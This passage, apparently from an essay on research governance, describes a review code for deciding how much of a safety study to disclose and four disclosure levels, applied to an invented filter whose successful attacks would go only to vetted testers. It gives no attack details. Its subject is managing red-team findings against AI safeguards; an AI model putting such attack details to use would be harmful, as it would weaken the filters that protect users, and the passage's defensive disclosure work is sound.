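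Navaie's code describes how such a review could work. The lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert record who could misuse the material, how much harm it could do, whether redaction would be enough and when to reconsider the decision. A public log names the people who signed the decision and the kind of material they withheld. Anyone can contest the decision, and at least half of the second committee must be new members.

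Navaie's four levels of disclosure are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders and delayed release. For the invented filter, the developer could publish the claim, sample sizes and results in full, and the hard prompts with redactions. It could show the successful attacks to vetted testers and release the attack details after fixing the weaknesses.
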